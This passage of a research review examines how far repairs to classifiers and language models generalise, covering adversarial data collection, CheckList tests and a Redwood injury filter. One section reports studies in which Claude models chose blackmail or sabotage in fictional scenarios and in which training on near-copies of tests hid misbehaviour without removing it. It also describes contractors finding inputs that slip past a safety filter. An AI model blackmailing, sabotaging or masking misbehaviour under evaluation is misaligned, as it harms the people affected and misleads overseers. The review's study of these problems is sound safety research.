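| | Misspellings | 1,682 | 1,412 | 1,448 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | Synonyms | 1,923 | 2,028 | 1,536 |
| | Misspellings | 2,597 | 2,325 | 1,746 |

The paper gives average reductions of 16.80% for the human data and 19.54% for the language model's. The counts in the table confirm the second figure but give 18.47% for the human data, so the two differed little. Without the table's first row, the human average drops to 11%. On the question task, several participants had not understood what the classifier was supposed to do. The human data cost $1,072 and the language model's $46.

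Lippmann and colleagues ran an attack program on one set of texts to collect errors for people and GPT-3.5 to explain. They then ran the same kind of attack on a separate test set to count the errors left after retraining. They acknowledge that the blind spots they found come only from these particular attacks. The reductions are therefore evidence about new cases from the same blind spots. The paper doesn't test whether a classifier repaired against synonym attacks also resists misspellings. It also doesn't count high-confidence errors on unaltered text, where overall accuracy changed by no more than about one percentage point.

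Most attacks still worked after the repair. Averaged over the six rows, the share of attacks that changed the label fell only from 76% to 74%, with either kind of data. After the film-review classifier was repaired with GPT-3.5's examples, the synonym attack's success rate rose from 88% to 93%, while high-confidence errors fell by a third. Much of the improvement probably came from classifiers making errors with less confidence, as in the photo experiment.

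A later version, *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2025), adds a larger classifier, Llama 2 7B, and a comparison with plain retraining on corrected errors. With the same number of added examples, retraining on corrected errors reduced high-confidence errors by 8% on average, compared with 22% for examples written by humans and 23% for those written by the language model. So a written explanation helped the repair extend to new cases.

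An accurate explanation of a blind spot may help much more. In a side experiment, the researchers planted blind spots in a small network by removing training reviews that contained certain words. They described these blind spots themselves, and a chatbot wrote matching examples. Retraining on these examples reduced high-confidence errors by 74% to 81%. But similar retraining also removed 55% of such errors from a network with no planted blind spot, so the accurate descriptions don't explain the whole reduction.

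### Leaving some kinds of test out of training

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, directly measured how far a repair extends to errors it did not target. They trained BERT on CheckList's template tests, leaving out different tests in different runs. In some runs they left out a single test, such as negated positive statements, but kept the other negation tests. In others they left out a whole capability, such as negation, or a whole test type, such as invariance tests.

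The paper reports scores that combine the share of tests passed with performance on ordinary data. When the training data mixed template tests with ordinary examples, the scores imply these pass rates:

| Tests used for measurement | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests, before training on any | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| New cases of tests used in training | 97% | 96% | 98% |
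| A test left out | 91% | 68% | 54% |
| A capability left out | 71% | 60% | 52% |
| A test type left out | 59% | 64% | 50% |

A developer who checked only new cases of the same tests would think the repair was almost complete. On reading comprehension, the repair did not spread even to other tests of the same capability. Sentiment was the exception, probably in part because the original training data had no neutral examples. That gap would have caused failures in many different sentiment tests, and learning about neutral sentences would have fixed them together. These figures include errors at every confidence level, but the sentiment classifier's average score on the tests was 0.97, so most of its errors were probably high-confidence.

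Mixing ordinary data into the training was essential. When Luz de Araujo and Roth finished the training with template tests alone, the share of ordinary reading questions the model answered exactly right fell from 84.58% to 3.82%. When they mixed in ordinary data, it was 85.45%. AdaTest's repair loop, which fixed errors on some topics it had not targeted, also mixed in original training data.

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) had already shown that success on new cases can mean different things. They fine-tuned classifiers on a few examples from tests designed to be hard, then measured them on the rest of each test and on ordinary data. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

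Two of the tests added an irrelevant phrase, such as "and false is not true", to the second sentence. After training on 100 examples, one classifier recovered over 90% of the accuracy it had lost on these tests, and it stayed accurate on ordinary sentences. It had apparently failed only because the original training data lacked such sentences. The extra examples brought little improvement on sentences with spelling mistakes.

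On a test of reasoning about numbers, 100 examples were again enough to recover all the lost accuracy, but accuracy on ordinary sentences fell substantially. The classifier had probably not learned arithmetic, because simple patterns in the test predicted most answers. In 35% of the test items, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the answer "neither". Three simple rules of this kind scored above 80%. In a reading test, the misleading sentence always came last in the passage, so a model could improve by ignoring last sentences. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar trade-off for questions about tables. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved results on altered inputs but lowered them on the originals.

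### When a repair teaches the missing feature

Neural networks tend to learn whichever pattern is easiest, as *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains. A network therefore learns the intended feature from a repair only if the easier patterns no longer predict the correct labels.

Once a developer adds white dogs to the pet classifier's training data, the white animals in it include both dogs and cats. Colour no longer predicts the label for white animals, so the classifier can reduce its training error by using nose shape. But every black animal in the data is still a dog, so the classifier may still label black cats "dog". Colour will keep predicting the label for black animals until someone adds black cats too.

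The new photos can also introduce a new shortcut. If all the added white dogs are standing on grass, the classifier can learn that a white animal on grass is a dog. It will then do well on similar photos but fail on a white dog on a sofa. Adding photos of white cats on grass would remove that shortcut.

The proportion of counterexamples a model needs to avoid a shortcut depends on the shortcut. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) found that the shortcuts that were easiest to learn required a smaller proportion. For some that were harder to learn, changing the proportion was not enough. Removing one shortcut can also make a model rely more on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls this the "Whac-a-Mole" effect and points out that any set of corrective edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data.

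Some errors are not caused by shortcuts. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), which describes a system that automatically improves small language models, reports errors that occurred because the model had never learned the relevant facts. More fine-tuning data did not fix these errors.

### Narrow repairs to language models

Repairs to recent language models also vary in how far they spread. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the small part of a model responsible for a recurring error. They built sets of school maths problems that shared a structure but differed in names and numbers. Switching off less than 1% of the units they examined in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, raised its accuracy on five such sets from 0–4% to 76–94%, though most of those problems had been used to locate the units. On reworded problems that required the same reasoning, switching off the same units added only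 8 to 23 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gain on reworded problems was 46 points.

They also retrained the located parts on mixed collections of errors, with different results for maths and medicine:

| Model and subject | Collected errors, before and after | Whole benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 0% → 53.5% | 80% → 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 6% → 75.5% | 73% → 77% |
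| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 3% → 78.5% | 59% → 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 0% → 81% | 59% → 59% |

In medicine, both models learned to answer about four fifths of the questions they had failed, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. A possible reason is that each medical question needs its own fact, whereas maths errors come from the same few faulty steps. The method of repair also mattered. A standard form of fine-tuning on the maths errors raised Qwen's benchmark score to 88% but lowered Llama's from 73% to 50%.

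Training on more errors of the same kind soon stops helping. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on failures found by ProbeLLM, the models improved on error-prone questions with up to 150 or 200 examples and then got slightly worse, perhaps because many of the failures were redundant. Their performance on general questions stayed stable. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) examined nine types of failure in an AI agent after a narrow repair. Only one type, repeated steps, changed by more than the normal variation between runs.

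A developer can try to make repair data more varied by describing the cause of a failure instead of copying the case. In *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026), an agent asked to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers missed one because it read only the first page of results. Later it accepted only two of ten payment requests on Venmo, again because it had read only part of the list. More training examples about Spotify artists might not have prevented the second failure, but examples about reading every page could address both.

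*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that training on harmful examples from one narrow domain can make a model behave badly in many others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that light fine-tuning reverses this effect, but warns against assuming the same of all bad behaviour. Both the damage and the repair seem to spread because the training changes something in the model that many behaviours share.

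*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares narrow and broad repairs of a similar problem in Anthropic's own models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage to reach a goal. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% with a larger training set of this kind. But training on scenarios so close to the test did not reduce bad behaviour in separate assessments.

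Training worked better with a very different dataset, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. This dataset produced the same improvement on the original test with about 1/28 as much text as the larger set of scenarios, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the responses to follow Anthropic's written principles more closely, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

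Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on near-copies of test scenarios makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. This evidence concerns a chatbot's choices rather than labels with confidence scores, but the risk for a classifier is similar.

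## Does repeated finding and fixing run out of errors?

A single repair usually leaves errors of other kinds, so the obvious next step is to let people attack the repaired classifier, repair it again and repeat the cycle. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Dynabench* that people will keep exploiting whatever weaknesses a model has, so in the limit the cycle will fix any bias.

### How a round works

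Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, ran three rounds on natural language inference, in which a model reads a short passage and a second sentence, then decides whether the sentence is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Workers on Mechanical Turk received a passage and one of these labels, and had to write a sentence that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. They saw the model's probabilities immediately and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.

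Two other people checked each apparent error, and a third settled disagreements. Writers earned a bonus for every confirmed error. Nie and colleagues built each round's test set only from confirmed errors and added the round's other sentences, including those the model had labelled correctly, to the training data. The next round's writers looked for errors in a model trained on the larger collection.

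| Round | Target | Apparent errors per attempt | Confirmed errors per attempt | Average time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.3 minutes |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 5.9 minutes |
| 3, all passages | RoBERTa, more training data | 17.5% | 8.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | The same | 14.8% | 6.9% | 5.6 minutes |

The writers' success rate fell by more than half after the first round. The last row is the fairest comparison with the earlier rounds, which used only Wikipedia, and shows a further small fall. These figures count every wrong label, whatever its confidence score.

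The checks mattered more as the model improved. Unconfirmed errors made up 11% of attempts in the first round and about 9% in each of the other two, while confirmed errors became much rarer. By the second round, about half of the apparent errors failed the check.

Nie and colleagues also replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a stronger model, so repair caused only part of the fall. Trained only on ordinary data, RoBERTa was right on 48% of the first round's test sentences, all of which had fooled BERT, while random guessing would get 33%.

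BERT's results show more clearly what the extra training data did. Only the first round's writers had tried to fool it.

| BERT's training data | Accuracy on round 1 errors | On round 2 errors | On round 3 errors | On an ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 91.3% |
| With round 1 added | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 91.3% |
| With rounds 1 and 2 added | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 90.9% |
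| With all three added | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 90.9% |

Training on each round's data helped a lot with new errors from the same round, and the second round's data also helped with errors from the first. But training on the first two rounds raised accuracy on the third round's errors only to the level of guessing. This is partly because the third round's writers were attacking a model already trained on the first two rounds, so they found errors that this training had not fixed. The cycle did little damage to performance on ordinary sentences.

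Dynabench turned the procedure into a public website with four tasks. Kiela and colleagues report confirmed error rates between 33% and 44%, but they pool the rounds, so the figures can't show a trend. The rate for natural language inference is 33%, but Nie and colleagues report 9.5% for their three rounds. Those rounds supplied nearly all of the same examples, so the two groups must be counting differently.

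The website's creators put the cost of an *Adversarial NLI* example at about $1, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for examples in two ordinary collections. They expect the cost to rise in later rounds, when more attempts fail.

### Does trying to fool a model produce better training data?

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested this with an experiment in which workers read the opening of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and highlighted the answers. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to try to fool BERT, to try to fool another model called ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model to fool. Everyone earned a base pay of 75 cents for five questions, and workers in the first two groups earned 15 cents more for each question that fooled the model. The project took seven months and cost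 about $50,000.

Kaushik and colleagues then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each source. They tested these models on questions that earlier researchers had collected by fooling models, and on 12 unrelated collections. The table gives some of the results for RoBERTa, as the share of answers that were exactly right:

| Test | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on a random sample from writers trying to fool BERT | Trained only on questions that fooled BERT |
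|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 12.8% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| Written to fool BERT | 20.0% | 31.3% | 30.2% |
| SQuAD | 66.4% | 65.4% | 60.0% |
| NewsQA | 44.0% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| TriviaQA | 47.0% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

Training on questions that had fooled BERT helped RoBERTa answer other questions designed to fool a model. On the unrelated collections, training on ordinary questions gave better results in 11 cases out of 12. The exception was DROP, whose creators had also kept only questions that models got wrong. So a developer who tested only on adversarial questions would have seen an improvement and missed the worse results on most of the unrelated collections.

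One likely reason is that the writers avoided what BERT did well. Among the questions held back for checking, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore gets fewer examples involving dates. Bowman and Dahl (2021) similarly argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that building a test set only from what one model gets wrong can leave out skills that the task requires but that the model already has.

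Wrong answer keys may also have contributed. If a worker highlights the wrong answer, a correct model appears to have failed, so these mistakes accumulate among the questions that "fooled" it. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about 20% of the questions, though they discarded all the work of anyone who failed too many checks. In *Adversarial NLI*, half of the later apparent errors went unconfirmed, and the confirmed ones were much more valuable as training data than the rest.

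Adding the new questions to an existing set of 23,100, instead of training on them alone, narrowed the gap on several collections. This fits the results on template tests, where mixing in ordinary data prevented most of the damage. But the experiment covers only one round, so it can't show what happens when writers face a model that keeps changing.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues made the task much smaller so that they could run 20 rounds. Workers wrote sentences about the same ten paragraphs in every round, and the model only had to decide whether each sentence definitely followed from its paragraph. Three groups of workers each wrote 550 sentences a round. The first group had no model to fool, the second tried to fool the same model in every round, and the third tried to fool a model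 that was retrained after each round. Other workers checked every label, whether or not the sentence had fooled a model.

For the final test, three of the researchers and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 varied sentences about the ten paragraphs, without interacting with a model or trying to fool one. Wallace and colleagues removed 21 sentences on which too few people chose the intended label, then measured human accuracy on the rest at 93.2%.

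Training on ordinary sentences gave the best results for the first four rounds, but adding more of them then helped little. By round 20, the model trained on sentences written against a changing model reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences, which implies that the ordinary sentences gave about 79% accuracy. Sentences written against a fixed model fell in between. The early lead of ordinary sentences fits the disappointing result from the single round of question writing, although that experiment used a different task and checked fewer labels.

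Wallace and colleagues attribute the later advantage to the variety of the sentences. Writers working against a changing model used a wider range of words and more complex grammar, and their sentences grew more complex over the rounds. The sentences also contained fewer shortcuts, so a model that saw only the sentence, without its paragraph, could guess the label 70% of the time, compared with 75% for ordinary sentences. The researchers suggest that such varied examples are hard to learn from in small numbers but more useful in large ones. Each sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but the researchers still judge them better value.

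The cycle did not run out of errors, even on only ten paragraphs. Wallace and colleagues stopped because accuracy on their validation data was levelling off, and the best model was still wrong on nearly 16% of the specialists' sentences after training on about 700 examples per paragraph. The improvement did not carry over to two existing test sets about other texts, where the models from all three groups did about as well as the model they had started from.

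### A filter for injuries in stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to build a classifier with as few misses as possible. A language model proposed the next sentence of a story, and the classifier had to block any sentence in which a character was injured. The task stood in for ones where a single miss could be catastrophic.

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, hired contractors to write passages that described injuries but that the classifier would accept. During training, a passage qualified only if the classifier put the chance of injury below 5%, so these were high-confidence errors. The contractors first worked unaided. GPT-3 then paraphrased their successful passages to produce more examples, and finally the contractors used a tool that marked influential words and suggested replacements.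 The researchers retrained the classifier on the results of each stage.

They measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find a failure:

| | Before this training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The training made failures about twice as hard to find, but a contractor with the tool could still find about 18 in an eight-hour day. Most of these failures also fooled earlier versions of the classifier, so they came mostly from old weaknesses that the training hadn't fixed rather than new ones it had created.

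On ordinary story passages, the training made no measurable difference. Among 2,447 injurious passages in a sample of about 100,000, the classifier missed two before the training, two after it, and three at one stage in between. It missed so few largely because the threshold was strict. In the final tests, the classifier blocked anything to which it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of injury, including around a quarter of harmless passages. Blocking these was a minor problem here because the language model could propose another sentence.

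The sample was too small to show whether the training helped. Halving the miss rate would have reduced the expected number of misses only from two to one. At 95% confidence, two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate as high as 0.26%. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling becomes very expensive for a classifier this reliable, so they instead measured how hard failures were to find.

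### What a falling success rate means

A writer's success rate depends on what the writer tries as well as on what the classifier gets wrong:

success rate = sum, over kinds of input, of (share of attempts) × (classifier's error rate on that kind)

The error rate in ordinary use has the same form, but with each kind's share of real inputs in place of its share of attempts. Repairs lower the error rate mainly on the kinds that writers try. Suppose the writers trying to fool a sentiment classifier know two ways of doing it, and nobody thinks of testing regional dialect:

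| Kind of input | Share of attempts | Share of ordinary inputs | Error rate before repair | Error rate after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums and dates | 50% | 1% | 30% | 5% |
| Sarcasm | 50% | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Regional dialect | 0% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Everything else | 0% | 92% | 0% | 0% |

The writers' success rate falls from 20% to 5%. The error rate in ordinary use falls only from 1.5% to 1.15%, because most of those errors involve dialect.

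The success rate can also stay level while the classifier improves. If the writers now discover dialect and try nothing else, they will succeed 20% of the time again, although the classifier is no worse on any kind of input and better on two. Something like this shift happened in *Adversarial NLI*. Reasoning about numbers featured in 38% of a sample of errors from the first round but in no more than 17% from the third, while errors that turned on the meanings of words became more common. (The third round's passages were also more varied, which may explain part of the change.)

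The success rate also depends on the writers' effort and skill. They may tire or get better with practice, and higher pay may make them try harder. But the success rate stayed roughly constant in the group that faced a fixed model for 20 rounds, so the falling rate in the group with the changing model probably came from the model and not from the writers. The specialists' test then showed that the changing model made fewer errors on the ten paragraphs, including on sentences that nobody had written to fool it.

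The hate speech task on Dynabench gives similar evidence. For *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), trained annotators wrote and labelled about 40,000 entries over four rounds. Later models were harder to trick and also did better on HateCheck, the separate suite of hateful and harmless posts, on which the final model scored 94%, according to Kiela and colleagues. HateCheck was not written to trick these models, so the improvement extended beyond the annotators' own tricks.

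The injury classifier, however, provides evidence that errors can remain after they become harder to find. Contractors attacking the later versions mostly produced borderline passages, but researchers using the same tool found failures with more direct injuries, partly because they searched in different ways. The contractors' slower progress had made the classifier look safer than it was. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the style of the contractors' passages, which would slow them down without making it much more reliable on ordinary stories.

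When a team's success rate at finding errors falls, a tester can therefore learn more by bringing in new people with different methods than by running another round with the same team. If the newcomers quickly find serious errors, the old team had run out of ideas while errors remained. If the newcomers also struggle to find errors, that is better evidence that the classifier has improved, though both teams may be missing the same kinds of errors. Estimating the error rate in ordinary use still requires a random sample.

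### Are the resulting tests fair to other models?

Researchers often reuse the errors from such a search to compare models. Bowman and Dahl object that this rewards models for being "different without being better". Suppose models A and B are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 inputs, with 40 errors in common. On a test made from A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 60%. A test made from B's errors gives the opposite ranking, although the two models are equally accurate.

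In the second round of *Adversarial NLI*, writers tried to come up with examples that would fool RoBERTa. After training on the first round, RoBERTa was right on 19% of the second round's test and BERT on 33%, although RoBERTa was the better model on ordinary tests.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied the problem with 18 models. Most of its evidence concerns test sets made by a program that removes questions that are easy for a chosen model. The choice of filtering model changed how the other models ranked, and nearly every model ranked several places lower on a set it had been used to filter. The filter also tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed, so the ranking depended heavily on disputed labels.

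Phang and colleagues' evidence on tests written by people is less damaging. The targeted model was again affected most, but the tests were harder for every model, and stronger models still tended to do better. They caution that people had written tests against only two of the 18 models, too few for firm conclusions.

Kiela and colleagues reply that writers can face several different models at once, and that developers should test new models on every round and on ordinary test sets. Using both A and B would treat them equally. The combined test would contain 160 inputs, and each model would get 60 of them right. But a new model C, also wrong on 100 of the 1,000 inputs, might get only 30 of these 160 wrong and score 81%. Kiela and colleagues accept that they can't account for future models, though they think a varied group of good models is a reasonable approximation.

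Bowman and Dahl prefer contests that measure how hard it is to find valid errors in each system. Ziegler and colleagues compared their four classifiers this way, randomly assigning each contractor a classifier each day without revealing which one it was. The errors then come from the system being tested rather than from an older model, but the result still depends on who is searching. These concerns don't matter to a developer who only wants to find errors in one classifier, because that search should target the classifier's particular weaknesses.

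### Do the findings hold for current models?

All of these experiments used models that are small by 2026 standards. The injury classifier had 304 million parameters, and Ziegler and colleagues thought many of its failures came from limited ability. They expected larger models to do substantially better but thought testers would be in much the same position. The success rates in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to fool a current model.

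Two results from 2026 are relevant to the more general findings, though neither repeats the full cycle of writing and retraining. Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate did not carry over to unfamiliar situations, so a low failure rate on familiar tests can evidently be misleading. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on ProbeLLM's failures, the gains soon stopped, much as they did with ordinary data in the 20-round experiment. But they did not update the search to target the retrained models, so the result doesn't test the advantage of doing so.

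It is less clear whether 20 rounds of human writing would still beat ordinary data. A current model probably makes fewer errors on short sentences like these, so each confirmed error would take longer to find. Checking would also be harder, because a larger share of the apparent errors would be the writers' own mistakes, and on difficult subjects the checkers may need to be experts.
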